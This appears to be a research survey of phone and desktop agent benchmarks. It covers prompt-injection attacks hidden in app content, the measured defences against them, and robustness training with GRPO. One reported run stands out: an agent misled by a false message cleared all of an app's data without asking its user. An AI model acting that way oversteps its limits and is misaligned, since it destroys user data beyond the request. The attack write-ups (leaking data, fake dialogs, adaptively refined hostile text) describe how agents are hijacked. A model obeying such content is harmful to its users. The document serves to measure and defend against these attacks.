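| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9 | 41.7 | Modified tasks and grading |

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so comparing it with Opus 4.8's 20.6% full completion would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Opus's partial-credit score of 54.8% is a closer comparison, but it covers a different set of tasks. Astra's full completion can't be estimated from its partial-credit score, since Fable 5.1 and Sai are 5 points apart on partial credit but more than 13 points apart on full completion.

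Scaffolds and graders also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a scaffold for long tasks, lets an agent use typed commands alongside the screen. Its tests used the same Qwen model configuration for the agent, the simulated user and the model-based part of the grading. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those of agents that work only through the screen, and the grader could favour work by the same model.

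### Longer tasks or weak generalisation?

The leading agents in the June tests scored about 79% to 83% on the first OSWorld but no more than 20.6% on the new one. The tasks changed as well as the apps, so the gap doesn't show that the agents fail at familiar operations in unfamiliar software.

The extra length could explain a fall of this size. Tasks on the first OSWorld took about 30 steps, while Opus 4.7 averaged 318 on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. By the earlier per-step calculation, an agent that completes 79% to 83% of 30-step tasks would complete 8% to 14% of 318-step tasks if it were just as accurate at each step, and Opus 4.7 completed 13.9%.

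That match may be a coincidence, because success within OSWorld 2.0 doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer. The table groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Human time (minutes) | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 25 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| 45 to under 90 | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 90 to under 137 | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 137 to under 163 | 21 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
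| 163 or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Opus's success rate was almost the same on tasks that take 90 to 137 minutes as on tasks that take under 45. The longest tasks seem much harder. Opus completed none of the 17, although with so few tasks its true success rate could be as high as 18%.

Even among tasks that should take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for the agents on average, and 44% were hard. A person can easily close a moving pop-up, but an agent that works from separate screenshots may click where the pop-up used to be. OSWorld 2.0 therefore places new demands on agents as well as requiring more steps.

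So a high score on the first OSWorld poorly predicts whether an agent can finish a long job, but the lower scores on OSWorld 2.0 can't show how much of the drop is due to weak generalisation. Researchers could measure this by testing agents on short tasks like the original ones in the newer benchmark's apps, then joining those tasks into longer jobs and seeing how much further performance falls.

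## Hostile content inside apps

Most of the disturbances in earlier tests simulated accidents, such as a badly timed advert or a lost tap. But strangers write some of the text in apps, and they may want the agent to do something specific, such as forward its user's contacts. Environmental injection is hostile content placed where an agent will encounter it while doing a harmless task for its user. The attacker controls only that content, which might be a message, post, advert or notification, and can't change the user's request, the model or the phone's software.

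The attack works because the user's request and the text on the screen both reach the model as input. *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents have no reliable built-in way to tell legitimate interface content from hostile material. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which hostile content gets the agent to do what the attacker wants.

### An attacker chooses the conditions

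Suppose an agent mishandles ten of 1,000 possible messages. If ordinary messages arrived at random, it would handle 99% of them correctly on average. But an attacker who finds one of the ten can send it to everyone who uses that agent, and could harm most of them.

The expected-loss calculation for ordinary interruptions also fails for hostile content, because an attacker makes the most damaging content appear most often. It works for adverts because how often they appear doesn't depend on how badly the agent handles them.

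### AgentHazard

*Hijacking JARVIS*, published in July 2025, describes AgentHazard, a test built on 58 AndroidWorld tasks in eight apps. While the agent works, software replaces the text in part of a screen with misleading text, both in the screenshot and in the accessibility tree. The researchers changed only the parts of the screen that an outsider could plausibly fill.

The tasks give more than 500 attack scenarios, each meant to make the agent tap something, leave the current screen or end the task too early. The hostile content ranges from generic instructions to text that mentions the task to text that a person wrote for that case.

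The tests covered seven agents with various models, 15 combinations in all. Generic text misled them in an average of 9.8% of runs, text that mentioned the task in 24.8%, and hand-written text in 28.8%. The most effective hand-written text was meant to end the task early, and it misled agents in 43.1% of runs. It cut the success rate of UGround, an agent that works from screenshots, from 48.3% to 12.1% when UGround used GPT-4o.

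A fall in task success can understate an agent's vulnerability. T3A, a text-only agent, completed 10.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o-mini when there was no attack. Hand-written attacks lowered that by only 1.0 point but misled the agent in 25.7% of runs. The drop was small because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway.

The damage can also go beyond the attacker's aim. In one run, the user wanted to delete a single recipe, but a false message said this was impossible. The agent decided the app was broken, opened the phone's settings and cleared all of the app's data, including every recipe, without asking the user.

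### GhostEI-Bench

*GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that appear while the agent is working. Its 110 cases use 14 apps on an emulator. In 75 cases, a deceptive window or text message interrupts the task. Another 11 test whether the agent mishandles private information already on the phone, and in the other 24 the user's request is harmful. Only the 75 clearly fit the threat described above, but the main results combine all 110.

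A language model judged each run. The researchers' "vulnerability rate" is the share of cases in which the attack fully or partly succeeded, excluding cases in which the agent failed the task without falling for the attack. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 16.4% (12 of 73 cases). The other ten combinations of model and scaffold had rates between 40% and 56%.

GPT-5 also completed the most tasks, 56.4%, and Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that capability and security can improve together. Their data can't establish this because they measured completion during the attacks. Nearly every case counts as a completed task, a successful attack or an ordinary failure, so an agent that falls for fewer attacks has more cases left to complete. The completion rate and the attack success rate therefore partly measure the same thing.

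### MobileWorldSafety

*MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts hostile content into the ordinary data of 13 apps. It adapts 142 tasks from MobileWorld, the benchmark that uses open-source substitutes for commercial apps, and simplifies some of the harder ones so that more agents will reach the hostile content.

Each task combines one of five carriers with one of seven harms. The carriers are messages addressed to the user, web pages, community posts, stored records such as calendar events, and responses from outside tools. The harms are:

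- disclosing sensitive data
- revealing details that endanger the user's personal safety, such as a home address
- causing financial loss
- taking an unauthorised action
- deleting data or disrupting an app
- writing false content
- spreading harmful content to others

A program checks the final state of the phone for signs of the harm, such as an email sent to the attacker's address. The attack counts as successful even if the agent also completed the user's task. A language model judges unclear runs, and it agreed with a human expert on 70 of the 76 runs checked.

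Attack success rates for the six agents ranged from 40.4% to 66.9%. Attacks placed in tool responses were the least effective against every agent. Those placed in messages addressed to the user worked well against all four general-purpose models, perhaps because an email or text implies some authority. Attacks that disclosed data, disrupted an app or produced false content succeeded often against most agents. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that disrupting an app and producing false content resemble normal work. Only Gemini 3 Pro was especially vulnerable to attacks that caused financial loss.

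### Agents that never reach the attack

An agent can appear safe because it fails to reach the hostile content. Its overall attack success rate is the share of runs that reach the content multiplied by the share of those runs in which the content misleads it.

Suppose agent A reaches the hostile screen in 90% of runs, and the content misleads it in 30% of those, so its attack success rate is 27%. Agent B reaches the screen in 40% of runs, and the content misleads it in 60% of those, for a rate of 24%. B looks safer although it is easier to mislead. If an update to B's navigation let it reach the screen in 90% of runs, its rate would rise to 54%.

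Chen, Li and colleagues therefore leave out runs that failed before the agent encountered the content. The last column below includes those runs for comparison.

| Agent | Tasks not excluded (of 142) | Attack success among those (%) | Attack success over all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 130 | 66.9 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 124 | 51.6 | 45.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 118 | 49.2 | 40.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 120 | 47.5 | 40.1 |
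| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 106 | 44.3 | 33.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 89 | 40.4 | 25.4 |

Counting the 53 tasks that MAI-UI failed too early would lower its attack success rate from 40.4% to 25.4% and make it look much safer than it is. The researchers also say that the two specialised agents' lower rates largely reflect their failure to carry out tasks. The table doesn't fully support that, since their rates are still lower after such tasks are excluded. If attacks had succeeded on all 53 of MAI-UI's excluded tasks, 89 attacks would have succeeded against it, about the same as Gemini's 87.

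The exclusions leave the agents with different tasks, so the comparison still isn't entirely fair. The 89 tasks left for MAI-UI may be simpler, and their attacks may be easier or harder to resist. Each agent also attempted each task only once, so these rates have a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Gemini clearly leads the rest, but the order of the middle four is uncertain.

Agents also take different routes through the same task. Jin and colleagues found that when a security researcher chose the location of the attack in advance, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B missed it in 22.9% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 13.3%. When they chose locations from each agent's own earlier run, the rates fell to 6.0% and 4.8%.

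### Clean scores and resistance to attack

A high benchmark score would offer some reassurance if better agents also resisted attacks better. The most direct evidence that they do comes from a second part of AgentHazard, which uses screenshots from 14 commercial apps. The agent chooses one action on one screen, so it always encounters the hostile content. These are the results for models that read only the text of the screen.

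| Model | Correct without an attack (%) | Misled by the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 21.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.8 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.6 | 37.3 |

The more accurate the model, the less often the hostile content misled it. Five models would fall into this exact reverse order by chance only once in 120 times, although three of the scores without hostile content are almost tied.

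The pattern disappears in AgentHazard's live tasks. Across the 14 combinations that faced all three kinds of attack, the rank correlation between clean success and the misleading rate for hand-written attacks is about 0.4, so agents with higher clean scores were, if anything, easier to mislead. The correlation is not statistically significant, since with 14 pairs it would need to reach about 0.54.

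Differences between scaffolds seem to hide the effect of the model. Hand-written attacks misled the stronger model less often in five of the six agents that ran on both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But with GPT-4o, the attacks misled M3A in 34.1% of runs and T3A in 22.2%, although both agents have the same clean score of 45.8%. M3A sees the screenshot as well as the text. On the recorded screens, adding images also raised the misleading rate, along with accuracy.

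Training can improve an agent's accuracy on clean screens while making it easier to mislead. AgentHazard reports that training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ordinary examples from its screenshots raised clean accuracy on held-out tasks from 32.3% to 49.5%, but also raised the misleading rate from 27.9% to 46.4%. Training on attacked screens instead gave similar clean accuracy and a misleading rate of 33.0%, still higher than before training.

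Among the three agents in MobileWorldSafety that have clean MobileWorld scores for tasks that need only the screen, those with higher clean scores also had higher attack success rates. The clean scores were 55.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 43.2% for GUI-Owl-1.5-32B and 26.3% for MAI-UI-8B. Three agents are too few to establish a trend, and the clean scores come from different scaffolds. One plausible reason for the pattern is that many of these attacks take several steps, so an agent has to be fairly competent to carry them out.

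Chen, Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-397B with and without hostile content. It completed 89 of the 142 tasks in the clean condition and 58 under attack, a drop of 22 percentage points. They report that most of the runs in which it followed the attacker were on tasks it would have failed anyway. They suggest that an agent struggling with a task may follow a simple hostile instruction as a shortcut. A clean success rate does not measure what an agent does on the tasks it fails.

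### Fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentHazard, GhostEI-Bench and MobileWorldSafety all use attacks that researchers write in advance and give unchanged to every agent. A real attacker can watch an attack fail and try something else. Jin and colleagues' system, MobileProbe, imitates this. It first records the agent doing the task normally, then chooses a screen on the agent's route where an outsider could place content. It tests hostile content there and revises it based on the agent's response, for up to 15 rounds.

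The test has 83 attack cases in 12 apps, built on MobileWorld tasks. In 44 of them, the attacker can only add text to content such as emails and posts. The other 39 use a fake dialog inside an altered app, which requires a more powerful attacker. For comparison, the researchers adapted fixed attacks from AgentHazard and GhostEI-Bench and placed them on the same screens.

| Measure (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro with UI-Ins-7B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
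|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task success | 54.6 | 56.6 | 26.5 |
| Fixed attacks, all cases | 6.8 | 8.0 | 34.5 |
| Adaptive attacks, all cases | 85.1 | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Fixed attacks, text only | 10.6 | 10.6 | 40.9 |
| Adaptive attacks, text only | 81.8 | 78.0 | 78.8 |

The two Gemini agents look far safer than GUI-Owl under fixed attacks, as their scores without attacks might suggest, but that advantage disappears under adaptive attacks. Both kinds of attack used the same screens, so differences in exposure can't explain the change.

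The fixed attacks were at a disadvantage because researchers had written them for other tasks and apps, so their 6.8% success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't measure how that model would do on the original benchmarks. MobileWorldSafety's attacks are also fixed, but they fit their tasks closely, and they succeeded 66.9% of the time against the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate of fixed attacks can depend as much on their quality as on the agent.

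The adaptive attacker also had more attempts. If 15 different attacks each had an independent 6.8% chance of success, at least one would work on 65% of tasks. This calculation, called pass@k, suits an attacker better than a user because an attacker can practise privately on a copy of the agent and send only what worked. The 85% figure is therefore roughly the share of tasks for which an attacker could find a working attack, and a single hostile message might succeed much less often.

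Some of the 85% may also be ordinary task failures. For text attacks meant to stop the user's task, the verifier counts any failure of that task as a success for the attacker, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 45% of the tasks even when there was no attack. This problem doesn't affect attacks meant to leak data or make unauthorised changes, which succeeded in 85% to 92% of cases.

A low attack success rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of safety because the set covers only the attacks that someone happened to include. Even if only 7 of 100 known attacks work, a new one may still succeed, and a developer can train an agent to recognise a published set. A high rate is much stronger evidence of vulnerability because it shows that working attacks exist. Adaptive tests can also underestimate risk. An older automated method, adapted to phones and given the same 15 rounds, succeeded against Gemini only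 56.6% of the time. If Jin and colleagues had used only that method, they would have underestimated the risk by nearly 30 points, and a better attacker might exceed 85%.

Users may not notice a successful attack, because the agent may still complete their request. Gemini did so in 68.1% of the runs in which an attack succeeded, and GUI-Owl in 46.4%. These figures cover only tasks that the agent could complete normally, and exclude attacks meant to stop the task.

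### Measured defences

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Chen, Li and colleagues told two models to treat content from apps as untrusted. They also tested one of the models with a stronger defence, which adds a scanner for hostile text and a check before risky actions. Chen, Song and colleagues tested reflection, in which an agent reviews its own behaviour.

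| Defence | Model | Attack success (%) | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6 to 37.0 | 58 to 60 of 142 |
| Warning | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 to 41.5 | 48 to 53 of 142 |
| Warning, scanner and action check | Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6 to 35.7 | 58 to 57 of 142 |
| Reflection | GPT-4o | 54.9 to 48.8 | 38 to 42 of 110 |
| Reflection | GPT-5-chat | 41.7 to 34.6 | 50 to 52 of 110 |

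The warning prevented a good share of the attacks but rarely helped the agent finish the task. With it, 17 fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen, but Qwen completed only two more tasks. The number of runs in which it resisted the attack but didn't finish the task rose from 2 to 20. For a user, an unfinished task is usually better than a leaked password. But every run contained hostile content, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would abandon ordinary tasks.

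Adding the scanner and action check stopped only two more attacks than the warning alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found that scanners were good at catching blatant commands, but many of the attacks in the study looked like normal app content. All the defences in the table faced fixed attacks, so the remaining rates of 35% to 49% may well understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

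The AgentHazard team found a similar weakness when they used GPT-4o-mini to look for suspicious screens. It flagged 98.3% of screens with a hostile pop-up but only 37.9% of those with hostile text in the app's own elements. It also flagged 10.3% of untouched screens. If false alarms were independent from screen to screen, about two-thirds of harmless 10-screen tasks would trigger at least one.

More reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents from hostile content. In GhostEI-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's vulnerability rate stayed at 40.0% when it used explicit reasoning, while its task completion fell from 50.0% to 40.9%. In MobileWorldSafety, attacks against Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 57.9% of the time with reasoning and 51.2% without it.

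Yan, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *LaSM*, made a model better at closing hostile pop-ups by strengthening some of the layers that process its input. They first noticed that attention in some of the deeper layers differed between runs in which a model closed a pop-up and runs in which it didn't, but strengthening those layers made the model worse at closing pop-ups. They then searched for a range that helped and settled on layers 7 to 18 of the 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B. LaSM multiplies the weights in those layers by 1.1 and needs no further training.

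In the main test, the model is given a screenshot with a pop-up, and only closing the pop-up counts as a success. With LaSM, Qwen2-VL-7B closed an average of 74.8% of pop-ups with text unrelated to the user's request and 61.1% of those with related text. Adding a warning with an instruction to reason step by step raised the figure to 99.3%.

The gains were smaller over whole tasks. In multi-step episodes from AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks, LaSM raised success under attack from 18.75% to 30.36%, a gain of 11.6 percentage points. The agent still failed more than two-thirds of the tasks. Yan and colleagues present the gain as a 61.92% relative improvement and describe the loss of performance on normal tasks as negligible.

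Those headline results come from 12 pop-up styles designed in advance, so they don't measure how well LaSM would work against an attacker who adapts to it. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it themselves. Closing the window also doesn't protect against hostile text in an email the user has asked the agent to read.

Both *Hijacking JARVIS* and *MobileWorldSafety* suggest asking the user to confirm consequential actions, which doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. Confirmation could have saved the recipes, because clearing an app's data is an obvious time to ask. Chen, Li and colleagues say agents with mandatory confirmation might behave differently from those they tested. Confirmation would help less against false content, because a wrong figure in a reply looks much like a right one to the user approving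 it.

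## Training agents to cope with disturbances

Warnings and confirmation requests don't change the model itself, but developers can also retrain it on tasks in which something goes wrong, in the hope that it learns to recover. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tried this with AnTrap, a benchmark they released in August 2026. An agent trained on pop-ups became much better at handling them, but one trained on ten kinds of disturbance handled those hardly better than an agent trained without any.

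### The ten disturbances in AnTrap

AnTrap has 236 tasks, 116 from AndroidWorld and 120 new ones in similar apps. To choose the disturbances, Gan and colleagues ran three agents through 600 everyday tasks on physical phones, studied what went wrong, and sorted the problems into four layers.

| Layer | Disturbance | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| State | External interruption | Shows a permission request, dialog, notification or full-screen advert |
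| State | Visual obscuration | Blurs or covers part of the screenshot |
| Thinking | Temporal conflict | Gives the model an old screenshot, usually from three steps earlier |
| Thinking | Visual hallucination | Replaces labels with misleading ones, such as "Delete" for "Save" |
| Action | Grounding error | Moves a tap 20 to 50 pixels sideways and up or down |
| Action | Type mismatch | Turns a tap into a long press, or reverses a swipe |
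| Action | Intent deviation | Taps a different button or types the wrong text |
| Round | State deadlock | Ignores everything the agent does for one or more steps |
| Round | Context disruption | Jumps to the home screen or the list of recent apps |
| Round | Loop | Presses the Back button |

Several of these disturbances imitate an agent's own mistakes. To simulate a grounding error, for example, the software moves the tap after the agent has picked the right spot. The agent's history still shows the tap it intended, so it can discover the problem only from the next screenshot.

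Each run has one disturbance, at a random point in the first 80% of the task's step allowance. Agents get 15% more steps than usual to give them time to recover. The longest deadlocks use up a quarter of the original allowance, which leaves an agent with about 10% fewer useful steps than in a clean run. The average deadlock lasts about half as long, so the extra steps roughly cover it.

### Losses for people and agents

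Gan and colleagues tested 16 models and a group of people. The agents' scores are pass@3, and the disturbed score is the average across the disturbances.

| | Clean (%) | Disturbed (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 93.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 66.5 | 7.7 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 47.7 | 15.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7 | 21.8 | 7.9 |

People faced only six of the ten disturbances, because the others don't apply to a human user. On the same six, Claude averaged 65.8% and GUI-Owl-7B 47.4%, so leaving out the other four doesn't explain why people's scores fell so little. All 16 models scored 4 to 15 points lower with disturbances.

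GUI-Owl-7B's drop in AnTrap almost matches the 15.5 points it lost in AndroidReality. By contrast, the 8B and 32B versions of the newer GUI-Owl-1.5 lost 20 and 25 points in AndroidReality but only 4 to 7 in AnTrap. This may be because AnTrap's disturbances are usually brief, while a changed display in AndroidReality lasts for the whole task. AnTrap also gives agents three attempts, which may reduce the drop.

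UI-TARS-1.5-7B has a clean score of 29.7%, even with three attempts. This is further evidence that the 64.2% in the AndroidReality comparison belongs to a different version of the model.

Four of the models come in two versions, one of which writes out its reasoning before acting. The two versions lost about the same number of points.

| Model | Drop without reasoning (points) | Drop with reasoning (points) |
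|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 5.8 | 7.1 |

The reasoning versions had higher scores on undisturbed tasks, so they still did at least as well as the others when something went wrong. But the averages include some large differences. A forced press of the Back button lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 26 points with reasoning and 4 without it.

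In AndroidFlux, the test in which one agent takes over after another's mistake, Lim and colleagues found that reasoning lowered recovery for four models and raised it for two. They suggest that reasoning helps only models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on screen tasks. At least one of the losses isn't specific to recovery, because reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's success from a clean start (from 36.3% to 11.3%) even more than its success after a mistake (from 30.0% to 17.5%).

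### How GRPO works

Gan and colleagues trained their agents with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, without needing a person's demonstration to copy. For each task, GRPO works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task eight times. Random word selection makes the attempts differ.
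2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. The advantage of attempt *i* is *A_i* = (*r_i* − mean) / standard deviation, where *r_i* is its reward.
4. The software adjusts the model to make the outputs in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update stops the model from changing too much at once.

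Suppose an advert covers the screen, and the agent closes it and finishes the task in two of the eight attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If seven attempts had succeeded, each success would have about +0.38 and the single failure about −2.65, so in both cases the rarer result has more influence per attempt.

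If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that recovers from a fault 5% of the time would fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time. GRPO can therefore only strengthen ways of recovering that the agent sometimes finds on its own.

The reward also doesn't separate useful steps from useless ones. If the agent taps the advert three times before finding the close button and then succeeds, the update makes those useless taps more likely too. This should mostly even out over many groups, since useless taps will also appear in failed attempts.

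### Results of three kinds of training

Gan and colleagues trained GUI-Owl-7B, which had the largest drop of the 16 agents, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had the lowest clean score. For each agent, they trained one version only on clean tasks, ten versions with a single disturbance each, and one with all ten disturbances mixed together.

These are the pass@3 scores for GUI-Owl-7B, in percent. The third column of scores shows how each version trained on a single disturbance performed on that same disturbance. For clean tasks, that column gives the average score of all ten versions.

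| Test condition | Before training | Clean training | Training on that disturbance | Training on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 69.1 |
| External interruption | 43.2 | 45.3 | 54.2 | 46.2 |
| Visual obscuration | 57.6 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 59.7 |
| Temporal conflict | 40.7 | 41.9 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| Visual hallucination | 58.9 | 59.7 | 64.0 | 60.2 |
| Grounding error | 59.3 | 62.7 | 67.4 | 62.3 |
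| Type mismatch | 55.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 58.1 |
| Intent deviation | 57.2 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| State deadlock | 42.4 | 42.8 | 44.9 | 43.2 |
| Context disruption | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 27.1 |
| Loop | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 |

Clean training raised the clean score by 6.8 points but the average disturbed score by only 1.2, so the gap between them grew from 15 points to 21. A developer who looked only at the clean score would overestimate how much the agent had improved for users whose phones show adverts.

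Training on interruptions had a much larger effect on how well agents handled them. After this training, the agent completed 128 of the 236 tasks, compared with 107 after clean training and 102 before any training. UI-TARS made a similar gain, from 28.0% to 36.4%. Training on loops raised GUI-Owl's total only from 84 tasks to 86.

Even for the specialised versions, part of the gains came from general improvement, since they also got better at clean tasks. Training narrowed GUI-Owl's gap between clean and disturbed scores from 20 points to 15 for interruptions. But its average gap across all ten disturbances hardly changed (15.4 points before training and 16.2 after), because the gap widened for deadlocks, context disruptions and loops. AndroidReality's recovery method, which needs no training, also raised both scores without closing the gap.

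The version trained on all ten disturbances is the most relevant to users, because an agent can't know in advance which one it will face. It averaged 49.1% with disturbances, compared with 48.9% after clean training. Gan and colleagues suggest that the agent got too little practice with each disturbance and may need more training examples, but they don't report a longer run to test this.

### Are some faults beyond training?

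Gan and colleagues divide the disturbances into those that agents can learn to handle by practising in a disturbed environment and those where the agents' reasoning limits performance. They put most state and action disturbances in the first group and the round disturbances, where training gained less than 3 points, in the second. They explain that agents rely on the current screen and make poor use of what happened earlier.

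A lack of successful attempts can't easily explain why training helped less with loops than with interruptions. Before training, UI-TARS passed 28.0% of tasks with interruptions, and GUI-Owl passed 35.6% of tasks with loops. UI-TARS started lower but gained 8.4 points, while GUI-Owl gained 0.8.

But the evidence doesn't establish that these faults expose intrinsic limits. With explicit reasoning, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a newer model about the same size as GUI-Owl-7B, scored 66.1% on clean tasks and 65.3% on tasks with loops. A model of that size can therefore cope with loops, even though GUI-Owl-7B didn't learn to from 600 training tasks. Gan and colleagues also didn't train the agents on worked examples of recovery, which they say might help with problems that depend on context.

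The description of the second group as multi-step problems is also doubtful. A context disruption is one press of the Home or recent-apps button, and the agent only has to reopen the app, which seems no more complicated than closing an advert. GUI-Owl-7B handles this disturbance badly, falling to 26.3%, but that doesn't establish that weak long-term reasoning is the cause.

The gains may also be limited to the disturbance each agent trained on. Gan and colleagues report each specialised version's score only on clean tasks and on that disturbance. An agent trained on pop-ups might have learned to check the screen more carefully, which would help with other faults, or it might have learned to recognise those particular pop-ups. By default, AnTrap takes its pop-up text from a bank of 92 templates, and the paper describes no separate bank for testing. Training an agent on nine disturbances and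 testing it on the tenth would better show how it handles a new problem.

The test tasks were also familiar to the agent. The 600 training tasks were AnTrap's own tasks with new random values, and the researchers removed any that exactly matched a test task. The agent may have practised adding one expense to the expense tracker and then faced a test with a different expense. The results therefore show that training carries over to new names and numbers, but not whether it carries over to new kinds of task or new apps.

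### New tasks and new apps

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, tested how well training carries over. They trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT with GRPO on AndroidWorld tasks, again using eight attempts per task and a pass-or-fail reward, but they held back different things for testing. One test used familiar tasks with new values, another used new kinds of task in apps the agent had practised with, and the last used new tasks in new apps.

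| What was new | Training instances | Test instances | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, dates and other values | 1,149 | 234 | 21.8 |
| Kind of task | 836 | 54 | 15.7 |
| App and kind of task | 905 | 48 | 8.3 |

The agent improved less than half as much in new apps as it did on familiar tasks. Its test scores on new tasks and in new apps also stopped rising early, although it kept improving on its training tasks. More practice on the same tasks would probably have improved its performance in new apps very little.

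These tests are small: a gain of 8.3 points is only four of the 48 instances, which come from 16 task templates. The contrast also looks bigger in the paper's summary, which sets the last two gains beside one of 26.1 points. The 21.8 points in the table is the fairer comparison, because the researchers got the 26.1 points from a longer training run that began with easy tasks, and measured it on all 116 AndroidWorld templates.

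The researchers then let the agent practise in the new apps. Eight practice tasks per app and 50 further training steps added 10.4 points when each app had its own model, and 6.3 points when one model learned all five. Each practice task needed a program to check whether the agent had succeeded. AndroidWorld supplies such programs, but a clinic's booking app doesn't. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) also studies adaptation after an agent meets a new app, and describes this experiment as the closest earlier work.

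Gu and colleagues' last test used both new apps and new tasks, so it can't separate their effects. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) separates them by giving 13 agents the same kinds of task in other apps of the same category, such as a different calendar. On AndroidWorld's own task templates, average success fell from 46.0% in the original apps to 32.7% in the new ones. On newly written templates, it fell from 45.2% to 31.4%.

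Developers had tuned several of those agents on AndroidWorld's templates. If the agents had learned skills that carry over to similar apps, their scores should have dropped less on those templates than on the new ones. Scores dropped 13.3 points on AndroidWorld's templates and 13.8 on the new ones, so on average the tuning gave almost no protection against a change of app.

Researchers had seen the same problem with an older kind of training, in which a model copies human demonstrations. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) collected the AndroidControl dataset of 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps and trained models on different amounts of it. They found that more demonstrations alone might be enough to make an agent dependable on tasks like those in the training data.

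Performance improved much more slowly on unfamiliar tasks and apps. Li and colleagues concluded that an agent given only the overall goal, without step-by-step instructions, would need ten to a hundred times as much data to perform robustly. Twenty people had spent a year recording the original set, so ten times as many demonstrations would take the same team about a decade. The models are now old and the test used recorded screens, so the exact multiple may no longer apply, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar apps has persisted in newer models and live tests.

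Many studies can't detect this difference because they test agents only in conditions similar to those they trained in. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes most evaluations of agents trained with reinforcement learning as largely confined to the training domain.

### Learning to undo a mistake

Another weakness of demonstrations is that they mostly show people doing everything right. An agent that copies them rarely sees a wrong screen, so it gets little practice at leaving one. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that such training can even weaken a model's existing ability to notice errors. They trained a model to check whether an action worked, undo it if it didn't, and try something else.

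They made most of the early training examples by altering successful recordings in one of two ways. The first method changes the goal so that a recorded action becomes a plausible mistake. For example, if a recording shows a person opening the alarm tab of a clock app to set an alarm, a language model can change the goal to setting a timer. It then writes the next step, in which the agent notices the wrong tab and goes back. The second method keeps the goal and inserts an action that does nothing, such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, followed by a step in which the agent recognises that nothing happened.

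The first method assumes that pressing Back restores the earlier screen. That assumption is reasonable after opening the wrong tab, but not after deleting a contact or sending a message, so the examples mainly teach agents to fix navigation mistakes.

In a later stage, the model attempts tasks from 215 templates in 11 apps. When it fails, the system finds the first wrong step, keeps the correct steps before it, and writes a better action and a way to recover from the wrong one. GRPO would give every step of that failed attempt the same negative advantage. Wu and colleagues' method gives the model a worked example of recovery even if it has never recovered on its own. This might help with the loops and deadlocks that GUI-Owl didn't learn to handle, but nobody has tested the method on them.

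AndroidFlux measures recovery directly by having an agent take over a task after another agent's first error. The new agent sees the earlier steps as its own and gets no warning of the error. Mobile-Agent-v3-7B completed 47 of the 80 tasks (58.75%) from a clean start and 31 (38.75%) when it took over after an error.

The error itself may account for only a small part of that 20-point fall. In a larger set of 312 cases, where a language model had located the errors, Lim and colleagues also tested agents from the step just before the error.

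| Starting point | Mobile-Agent-v3-7B (%) | GUI-Owl-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start | 63.5 | 56.7 |
| Just before the error | 49.7 | 40.4 |
| Just after the error | 45.2 | 27.2 |

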